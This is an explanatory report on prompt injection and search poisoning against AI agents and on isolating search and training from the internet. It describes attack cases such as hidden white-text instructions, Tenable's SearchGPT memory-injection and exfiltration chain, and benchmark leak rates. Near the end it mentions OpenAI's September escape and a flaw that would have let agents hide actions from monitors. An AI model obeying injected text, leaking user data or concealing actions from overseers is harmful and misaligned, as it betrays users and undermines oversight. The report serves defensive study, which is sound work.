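Attackers already hide instructions on the public web. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

People in ordinary disputes have also planted instructions for AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes a man in Connecticut, representing himself in court, who hid white text in his filings instructing any AI reviewer to agree with him and treat an earlier ruling as a mistake. He lost his right to file electronically. In Brazil, lawyers put an instruction in a petition for the court's AI system to contest the petition only superficially, and the system flagged and blocked the instruction. Both cases involved court documents rather than search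 results, but Tarn Castings has the same kind of interest in what the manager's assistant concludes, and it controls its own website and any draft contract it sends her.

A page with no hidden text can also do harm if somebody fills it with false claims and gets it to rank well. Marketers already write pages for AI assistants to pick up, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, reports that researchers could influence AI answers by manipulating public web content in this way.

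Obscure subjects are probably the easiest to poison because few other pages compete. For Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, researchers built websites on subjects that hardly anyone else had written about, including their own team, the "LLM Ninjas". When they asked ChatGPT about the team, it used their site as a source. A medium-sized foundry may not be much better documented than that team. Tenable warned that AI companies choose sources partly by search-ranking scores, which "are not security boundaries".

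With cached search, a crawler can store a harmful page before anyone notices. Suppose someone breaks into a trade magazine's website on Monday and the magazine repairs it on Tuesday. A copy that the crawler took on Monday night can keep reaching assistants until the crawler returns. OpenAI acknowledges that cached pages in Lockdown Mode can contain injections. Even while the attack is running, a person who checks the site may see nothing wrong, because a server can send the injection only to assistants. Tenable's server did this by recognising ChatGPT's browsing requests from their headers.

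One advantage of a stored index is that the provider can scan its copies before any assistant reads them and delete a bad one for every user at once. The scan would need to be thorough, because a few harmful documents can be enough to change an answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI systems that retrieve documents over several rounds, cites research in which five crafted documents made such systems give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The survey also warns that every extra round of retrieval is another chance to retrieve an injected page.

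### 1,068 attacks on each model

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow instructions hidden in text they retrieve. They built an agent with two tools. One searched a company's internal documents, which included a secret about an invented "Project Alpha", and the other fetched text from websites.

The user asked the agent to summarise a blog post. The post contained part of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence and, in white text on a white background, instructions to look up the secret, add it to the end of a web address and request that address. An attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server.

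The team used 89 attack templates, each in its original form and in 11 altered versions. Some alterations rephrased the instructions or translated them into Hindi, and others replaced words with emoji or inserted invisible characters. The team tried each of the resulting 1,068 attacks once on each model.

Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attacks. The next most vulnerable models, Mercury and the larger Qwen3, leaked it in 29.1% and 28.3%. Several models scored 0.0%, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. The team found no clear relation between a model's size and its resistance, as a comparison within four families suggests:

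| Family | Smaller model | Attacks that succeeded | Larger model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 32.8 billion parameters | 8.2% | 235 billion | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 | 109 billion | 14.8% | 402 billion | 10.1% |
| Hermes 4 | 70 billion | 6.0% | 405 billion | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss | 21 billion | 1.0% | 117 billion | 0.0% |

The larger model did better in three of these families, but much worse in the fourth. Models from the same company tended to have similar scores. Rall and colleagues attribute much of this to training, though they didn't test that explanation directly. They point out that OpenAI trains its models on examples where text from a tool conflicts with instructions from the developer.

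The attack templates worked best when the instructions weren't disguised, probably because a model has to understand an instruction before it can follow it. A disguise would help more against a filter, which this agent didn't have. Some of the successful templates had been public since 2023, so model developers had had two years to train against them.

The experiment sent the agent straight to the malicious page, so the attacker didn't have to get it into any search results. The scores therefore measure what happens after the agent reaches a malicious page. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

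### One bad page among real ones

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in three kinds of search program, under conditions closer to everyday search. The researchers asked harmless questions, retrieved real web results, and added one unreliable page that another AI model had written. The 300 test cases were divided equally among hidden instructions, harmful advice, bias, advertising and misinformation.

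GPT-4.1-mini did worst. The bad page influenced its answers in 90.5% of cases when the program searched for the user's exact words and the model answered at once, 77.8% when the model could choose its own searches, and 57.4% in a deep-research program that searched in several rounds. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing its own searches, at 4.6%.

Some other kind of bad page was usually a bigger problem than hidden instructions. When GPT-5 chose its own searches, it followed no hidden instructions, but other kinds of bad page still misled it. In the deep-research program, GPT-4.1-mini followed hidden instructions in 9.4% of cases and repeated misinformation in 77.2%. Users would have had trouble noticing that a bad page had affected an answer. Among models that chose their own searches, the AI judge rated answers slightly more helpful on average when the bad page was present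 (92.2 out of 100, against 91.4).

Adding a warning about unreliable websites to the model's instructions barely helped. Checking each result with a separate filter cut the failure rate roughly in half, although the filter caught only 44% of the bad pages. The filter ran on GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that had been so easy to mislead. The model could recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, but it still relied on them when writing an answer. Forcing GPT-4.1-mini to make nine searches instead of three also reduced its failure rate, from 49.9% to 36.7%.

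These rates don't predict how often search goes wrong in practice, because every test contained a bad page and the team kept only cases that had already misled a small model. In other ways the test was lenient, since the bad page always came last in the list and nobody had asked the AI that wrote it to be persuasive.

Dong and colleagues also sampled 8,933 highly ranked pages from real search results, and 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar low-credibility sites. If such pages were spread evenly, the chance of finding at least one would be about 20% among five results (1 − 0.957^5) and about 73% among 30, which an assistant can easily read for one question. They aren't spread evenly, so the chance must be lower for some subjects and much higher for others. Turning on search changed one model's yes-or-no answers to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting a risky or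 unproven treatment.

### How well current models resist

Developers have relied heavily on training, and the models of 2026 resist injections much better than most of those in the Augsburg study. The size of the improvement depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Several companies use a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan to estimate the probability that at least one of a given number of attacks on the same scenario succeeds.

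Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5 and its rivals, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for Astra. For comparison, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an earlier Gray Swan test that used especially strong attacks, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface.

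| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200, or 57.1% with extra safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
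| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 27.0% in 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 8.5% in 15 | OpenAI |

Opus 4.5's attack success rate rose from 4.7% on one attempt to 33.6% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have reached 38% and 99%. The measured rates were lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts achieve little against the hard ones.

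Someone attacking through search can make many attempts with little effort. They can open an account with the same assistant, rewrite the page until the attack works, and only then publish it. One page can also reach many people. If an attack succeeds in 0.2% of readings, a page that 10,000 assistants read would succeed about 20 times, and a page that the attacker had tested beforehand might succeed far more often.

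The benchmark scores are hard to compare across companies. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 20.0% in one set of results and 27.0% in the other, perhaps because the companies used different attacks or different versions of the model. The table therefore doesn't reliably show that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5.

Scores for the same model also vary between tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% succeeded, or 2.09% with safeguards, when Gray Swan's Shade tool adapted its attacks to the model in a coding environment. Opus 4.6, by contrast, resisted all 200 attempts in a more constrained coding environment.

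None of these figures measures web search specifically. OpenAI used to publish a search test but retired it because recent models do too well on it. Its remaining internal test covers instructions in any outside content. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on that test, compared with 96.23% for Sol. That is an 18-fold drop in failures, while the Gray Swan rate fell only about threefold. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train its models and in the internal test, so the larger improvement may partly reflect familiarity with that attacker's style.

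Instructions inside content are also harder to resist than a user's direct attempts to override the rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red succeeded against Sol in about 0.05% of direct attempts, but in 3.77% when the instructions came through a tool.

The most encouraging result is for browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. As with Anthropic's test of its blocking tools, a perfect score can't rule out rarer failures, and the true failure rate here could still be about 2%. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

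Training a model on more attacks doesn't always help. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, who also ran the PromptGuard comparison, used two automated tools to attack a small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The team retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because they were easy to hijack. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The same pattern appeared in three of four such comparisons. The team's partial explanation, reported by Help Net Security, is that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection contained more attacks but few new ideas.

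The team's own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request, much like the second check that Siu and colleagues propose. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 attempts still hijacked the agent at up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

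### When a separate model reads the pages

A provider can also change the structure around the model, as OpenAI had already done with ChatGPT in 2025. Tenable found that ChatGPT opened web pages through a second model, which identified itself as SearchGPT. This second model was very easy to manipulate, but it had nothing private to reveal because it had no access to the user's memories or conversation.

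Harmful instructions still reached ChatGPT through the text that SearchGPT returned. The researchers posted a malicious comment under a blog article and asked ChatGPT to summarise the article. SearchGPT followed the comment and ended its summary with new instructions for ChatGPT. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT processed the whole conversation again and followed those instructions, which were in its own side of the conversation.

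A display bug hid any text after the first word on a code block's opening line, so the user saw only a normal summary. ChatGPT could then leak the user's information through links to images. OpenAI's software checked links before showing them, but it always approved addresses on bing.com, and Bing's tracking links can redirect to any site in its index. The researchers had Bing index one page for each letter and used links to those pages to spell out the data, as Radware did with ZombieAgent.

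SearchGPT could also get ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory, so the leak continued in later conversations. Tenable's advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* described that flaw as unpatched at publication. Tenable did most of its work on GPT-4o, confirmed several of the attacks on GPT-5, and helped OpenAI fix some of them.

SearchGPT's isolation kept private data away from the model that read web pages, but it let that model send unrestricted text to the model that held the data.

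### Deciding what to do before reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a stricter rule that once a model has read untrusted text, the software around it must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each of their six patterns limits the tasks an agent can do in order to provide such a guarantee.

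With plan-then-execute, the model lists its steps before it reads anything from outside. The manager's assistant might plan to search for "Tarn Castings late deliveries", open the first five results, summarise them and show her the summary. The software refuses any other step, so a hidden instruction can't add a visit to an attacker's site. The plan also needs to specify the search terms. If it leaves the terms of a second search to be chosen later, a page can influence them, and they could include the discount.

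Code-then-execute replaces the list with a short program, which can contain choices prepared in advance. For example, if fewer than three pages mention deliveries, the program could run a second search with terms the model had already written.

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model with no tools reads each page and fills in a small form. For Tarn Castings, the form might have one field for whether the page reports late deliveries (yes or no) and another for how many weeks late they were (a number). The software rejects any other reply, so the model cannot pass on a sentence. Ordinary code can then count the answers, or a model with tools can work from them safely.

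The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, allows longer text but hides it from the model that uses the tools. This privileged model also plans the work, while a separate quarantined model reads the pages. The software stores the quarantined model's summary in a named container, such as `$SUMMARY`. The privileged model can tell the software to show `$SUMMARY` to the manager, but never receives the contents. ChatGPT had a quarantined reader in 2025 but did not hide its output from the main model. The summary would have to stay hidden in later messages too, so if the manager asked about its second point, the privileged model would have to pass her question to the quarantined one. The software should also remove links and images from the summary before showing it, since either could leak data.

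The remaining two patterns are more limited. An action-selector turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never receives the result. Context minimisation deletes text after the model has used it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mainly use it against hostile text in the user's own request, but a provider could also use it to remove the contract before the search results arrive.

| Pattern | What it guarantees | What the manager would give up |
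|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Web pages can't influence the model at all | Any answer based on the pages; she would have to read the results herself |
| Plan-then-execute | A page can't add actions to the plan, though it can alter the text that the actions handle | Following up a lead, such as a lawsuit that one page mentions |
| Code-then-execute | The same, for every branch of the program | Follow-ups that the program didn't anticipate |
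| Map-reduce | A page can't affect how the other pages are read, only its own entries | Explanations, quotations and any problem missing from the form |
| Dual LLM | Text from the web never reaches the model that can use tools | Next steps that depend on a page's meaning, unless a yes, a no or a number can express it |
| Context minimisation | Deleted text can't affect, or leak through, later steps | Comparing the reviews with the terms of her contract |

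### A false review with no instructions

Suppose a rival of Tarn Castings pays someone to post a review on a trade forum. The reviewer claims to have waited 11 weeks for pump housings and found cracks in four of the 40 that arrived. None of this happened, but the review is well written and contains no instructions.

All the patterns would work as designed. The assistant would follow its plan, and no private data would leave. The model reading the forum page would enter "yes" and "11", both of which the form allows. The manager might then turn down the renewal and lose an 18% discount because of a fake review.

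Using the median (the middle value) instead of the average can limit the damage from one false page. If five pages report delays of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 11 weeks, the average is 3.8 weeks, but the median is 2. The median stops helping once the rival controls most of the pages. With three false reviews, the delays might be 2, 3, 11, 11 and 12 weeks, with a median of 11. Planting three reviews of a foundry that few people write about would take little effort.

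Isolation can make this kind of fraud harder to spot. A model that read all five pages together might detect that three of them described the same cracked housings in nearly the same words, but in the map-reduce pattern each model receives only one page. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the assistant cannot search to check whether the reviewer's company exists unless the plan already included that search.

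The manager has better evidence than any of these reviews. Her company already buys from Tarn Castings, so its own records should show when each delivery arrived, and nobody can change those records by posting on a forum.

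## What does separation cost, and how can anyone check that it holds?

Running a search service on its own network takes engineering time, but users notice little apart from the occasional refused PDF. Cached search affects them more, because the page they need may be missing or old. With vendor search, the provider pays another company for each query and depends on that company's servers.

### Pages that a cache doesn't have

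OpenAI says its offline web search may lack pages from sites that block crawlers, require a login or depend heavily on scripts. Pages that are new, rarely visited or buried deep in a site may also be missing or out of date. OpenAI updates some pages quickly but doesn't promise a schedule for any particular page.

Much of that list could apply to Tarn Castings. A medium-sized foundry's website gets few visitors, and the forum where its customers complain may require a login. A notice that the company lost a furnace last week would be a new page on an obscure site. If the purchasing manager gives ChatGPT the address of that page, it may reply that it can't open the page, so she at least learns that something is missing. If she asks a general question about the supplier, she may get a fluent answer that doesn't mention the loss of the furnace.

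Cached results may also lack the date when OpenAI stored the page, so the manager couldn't rely on one to prove what delivery times Tarn Castings advertised on the day she signed. OpenAI recommends official documents, uploaded files or archived records for that purpose.

### How well agents work from stored pages

Researchers often test search agents on a fixed collection of pages because the live web changes too much for a fair comparison. BrowseComp, a widely used test, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find online. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a fixed version with 830 of the questions and 100,195 documents. OpenAI's o3 model looked for pages supporting each answer, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking the evidence. The team then added misleading pages on similar subjects.

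Searching the same pages, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a search tool that matches words and 70.1% with one that compares meanings using embeddings. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% and 35.4% with the same two tools, but 93.5% when the researchers gave it the right pages directly. So a provider with a good collection of stored pages can still give poor answers if its search tool doesn't find the right ones.

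These scores don't measure how often a real cache would contain the evidence, because the team deliberately put the evidence there. The team also dropped 137 questions because it couldn't download every supporting page.

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a collection that wasn't built around the questions, made up of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. AI agents and a human reviewer looked for evidence for every fact in each BrowseComp-Plus question. Only 80 of the 830 questions made the final set, 43 of them after changes to the question or answer. That probably understates the collection's coverage, since the agents searched by matching words and may have missed some evidence. But the collection still fell far short of supporting all the questions, despite being about 5,500 times larger than the original BrowseComp-Plus collection.

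On those 80 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85% with search and 52.5% without it. The 85% applies only to questions whose evidence the researchers had already found in the collection.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed the supporting documents from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and left the misleading ones. Without search, six models had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they searched the remaining documents, the average fell to 6.2%. A model that finds related pages but not the supporting evidence may therefore do worse than one that doesn't search at all.

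The effect on a cached service depends on how many questions its stored pages can support. If the cache has the evidence for a share c of questions, and the model answers a share a of those correctly and a share b of the rest, its overall accuracy is

c × a + (1 − c) × b.

Suppose a is 85% and b is 6%, roughly the figures in the last two experiments. This is only an illustration, because the experiments used different models and scoring. Accuracy would be about 77% with evidence for 90% of questions, and about 53% with evidence for 60%. Even a model that answered every supported question correctly would reach only about 62% if it had evidence for 60% of questions.

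Models do even worse on questions about recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* tests them on 335 new questions, each depending on a fact published in the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With live search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. Human searchers found the two sets about equally hard, so high scores on older questions seem to depend partly on what models remember. Those scores overstate how well the same models would find this month's news about Tarn Castings. A cache last updated more than 90 days ago could hardly help with questions about facts this recent.

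None of these experiments directly compares cached search with live search. *SearchArt* (2026) lists scores on both the live-web and fixed-collection versions of BrowseComp. GPT-5 scored higher on the fixed collection (70.1%, against 54.9% on the live web), while Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on the live web (84.3%, against 74.3% on the fixed collection). But the scores come from different reports with different set-ups, and the fixed version has fewer questions. Claude Opus 4.5 has two scores on the fixed version alone, 70.5% and 85.3%, so a change of set-up can matter more than the choice between live and stored pages.

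Live search can also miss pages. *ScholarGym* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents often failed because websites blocked automated visitors or took too long to respond.

### What an outside search company costs

*Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the delivery company DoorDash, gives the clearest figures on price. It describes a gateway that connects any model to several search companies, and compares it with the search built into the models' own services. The comparison used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and 500 from FreshQA, which includes recent events. Accuracy and price in the table are averages over five models.

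| Search | SimpleQA accuracy | FreshQA accuracy | Price per 1,000 SimpleQA queries | Median time per SimpleQA question, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 56.4% | $0 | 0.5 seconds |
| Built-in | 87.7% | 72.6% | $20.00 | 2.7 seconds |
| Bright Data, through the gateway | 86.1% | 68.0% | $1.80 | 3.9 seconds |
| Serper, through the gateway | 83.3% | 67.3% | $0.67 | 2.1 seconds |

Bright Data came within two points of built-in search on stable facts, for less than a tenth of the price. Built-in search was the most accurate on FreshQA for all five models. Bright Data was slower than built-in search with every model, but Serper was faster with two of the five, so vendor search didn't always add delay.

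The gateway can also store results and reuse them. When the team ran the same 500 queries twice, the gateway answered almost all of the second batch from storage and took about a third of the time. That test was designed to show the most that storage could save. DoorDash's shopping queries repeated less often, and reusing stored results cut the search bill by about 18% for one set of them and 2% for another.

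This study compares one kind of live search with another, so it can't show what would be lost by using a cache. It used models from 2024 and 2025 and didn't test security. The prices are what customers pay, and a provider's own costs may be quite different.

Depending on one search vendor can be a serious problem. The agents in *ArcticSwarm* (2026) sent each query to Brave first, then to two backup companies if Brave failed. Brave failed on 6,008 of 17,125 different queries, or 35.1%. The backups answered 5,626 of those, which reduced the overall failure rate to 2.2% but meant sending thousands of queries to at least one more company. Aboah Boateng and colleagues warn that vendors can also change their prices, usage limits or indexes.

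A vendor is also a new target for attackers. If several AI companies use the same vendor, someone who breaks into it may get queries from all of their users. The intruder could also change the results, for example by putting a false review of Tarn Castings at the top of the results every assistant receives.

Splitting the queries among vendors limits the damage from any one breach but makes it more likely that at least one will happen. Suppose each vendor has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year. With three vendors, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 5.9%, though each breach would expose only a third of the queries. The expected share of queries exposed is 2% with one vendor or three. If the vendors are backups that receive the same queries, the expected share goes up.

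### One search, several logs

Suppose the manager discovers that the complaint about 11-week delays was fake and asks how it got into her answer. The provider's log has the query and the text the model received. The search service's log has the page's address, any redirects and the time of the visit. If a vendor ran the search, only the vendor knows why that page ranked so highly. On one network, a single system could record all these steps in order. When search is separated, the logs may use different clocks and be kept for different lengths of time, and the virtual machine that opened the page may no longer exist.

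Searching again later may not answer the question either. *LongSearchEval* (2026), another test of search agents, warns that live web pages may have changed, moved or disappeared when they are checked again, so its researchers keep excerpts. A cache would make the search repeatable if the provider kept every version of each page with its date.

The provider can avoid much of this loss by giving each request a new random number, which both sides of the split record along with the time and a copy of the text. The search service should send its records to storage where it can add entries but not change or delete them, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence. Because each request gets a new number, a vendor who sees the numbers can't use them to link the manager's queries.

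If a company buys its AI from a provider, separating search may even give it a better record of its searches. Built-in search can leave users unable to see how results were chosen. DoorDash's gateway attaches a source address to each snippet, so engineers can log which pages the model received.

### Is it worth cutting training off from the internet?

The dispute over overhead is mostly about training, because a training cluster needs many connections while a search service needs only a few. OpenAI said in August 2026 that tightening its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", partly because staff had to review workloads individually.

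Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that complete physical separation would practically require research teams to move into the data centres. He said he didn't know whether the security benefit would justify such a large burden for one company acting alone (reported in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, 2026).

UNN also quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer on why the company couldn't just disconnect its models. The engineer said that training runs need many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments. For example, OpenAI used to connect some of its sandboxes to Artifactory, a third-party service for installing software packages, and removing that connection means finding another way to supply the packages. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports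 that the engineer still thought the problem could be solved.

OpenAI has since adopted offline training, but not the physical separation Adler described. Its models have no permitted route to the live web, but the cluster keeps some external connections. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that monitoring and testing still need them. Researchers can therefore presumably keep working from their offices, which avoids the biggest drawback in Adler's argument. But OpenAI has to secure every remaining connection, and its September escape went through a supporting service.

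Adler's point about acting alone still matters because much of the benefit of offline training goes to the owners of outside websites, while the company that adopts it pays for the engineering and may fall behind its rivals. A rule for all the leading companies would spread the burden more evenly. OpenAI isn't entirely alone, since Anthropic has also taken its internal evaluations offline, but that is a narrower step than changing how it trains its models.

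It is also unclear how much models lose by training offline. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues that live-web training isn't always necessary, based on a research agent with 8 billion parameters that learned entirely from stored examples. But the agent's developers used the real web to create its training tasks, and results from a small agent may not carry over to the largest models. OpenAI hasn't published its own comparison.

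### Testing the boundary

The simplest test is to run a small program inside the search service and have it try to connect to forbidden addresses, such as the cloud metadata service or an internal database. It should try the tricks that worked on Microsoft and OpenAI, including redirects, and send name lookups as well as ordinary requests. Every attempt should fail and set off an alert. The program should also try to open a permitted public page. If that fails too, the machine may be offline, and the other failures don't show that the separation works. The provider needs to repeat the test after every network change, because one new rule can reopen a route.

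This test covers only the addresses somebody thought to include. In a configuration review, engineers instead read the firewall rules, name-server settings and account permissions to work out everything the service could reach. If reviewers had asked where OpenAI's name server sent lookups it couldn't answer itself, they might have found the September gap. A review can miss bugs in the software that enforces the rules, so a provider needs both the test and the review.

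Fake credentials can reveal a break-in that has already happened. The provider leaves a fake database key on the page fetcher's machine and sets an alarm that goes off if anyone tries it. Legitimate software never uses the key, so false alarms should be rare. If the machine holds one real key and three convincing fakes, an intruder who tries one at random has a 75% chance of setting off the alarm. A different fake key, stored only inside the internal network, can show that someone has crossed the boundary. The absence of an alarm proves little, because a careful intruder may not use any of the keys.

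The most demanding check is an adversarial test, in which the provider gives skilled testers full control of one page fetcher and asks them to reach the internal systems. This tests OpenAI's August rule that one compromise must not be enough, and the testers don't first have to find a bug like the one in Brotli. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026), OpenAI is also investing in AI models that continuously test its network boundaries with simulated attacks.

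OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its red-team agents had found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes in its research environments. Its statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, said the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. OpenAI now includes such tests in its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead. It will have to keep repeating the tests because it expects more capable models to find weaknesses that current ones missed.

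Outsiders have checked only part of this. Diario TI, citing Reuters, reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes. Public vulnerability records and software patches confirm some of OpenAI's October account, but they can't show whether the whole boundary works.

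For a full check, outside testers would need access to the configuration, control of a machine inside the boundary, and permission to retest after the fixes. They would also need to examine the search service that customers use, because the page fetcher behind ChatGPT could have flaws even if the training cluster is sound.

The manager's employer can't run those tests, but it can check one promise about cached search. Its IT staff can put a page at a long, random address on their own server, tell nobody about it, and ask ChatGPT to open it. In offline mode, ChatGPT should fail to open the page, and the server's log should show no visit then or over the next few days. The check is useful because OpenAI says ChatGPT may not display a label confirming that offline search is on. The check can't show whether a search company received the query, or what an intruder could reach from OpenAI's crawler.
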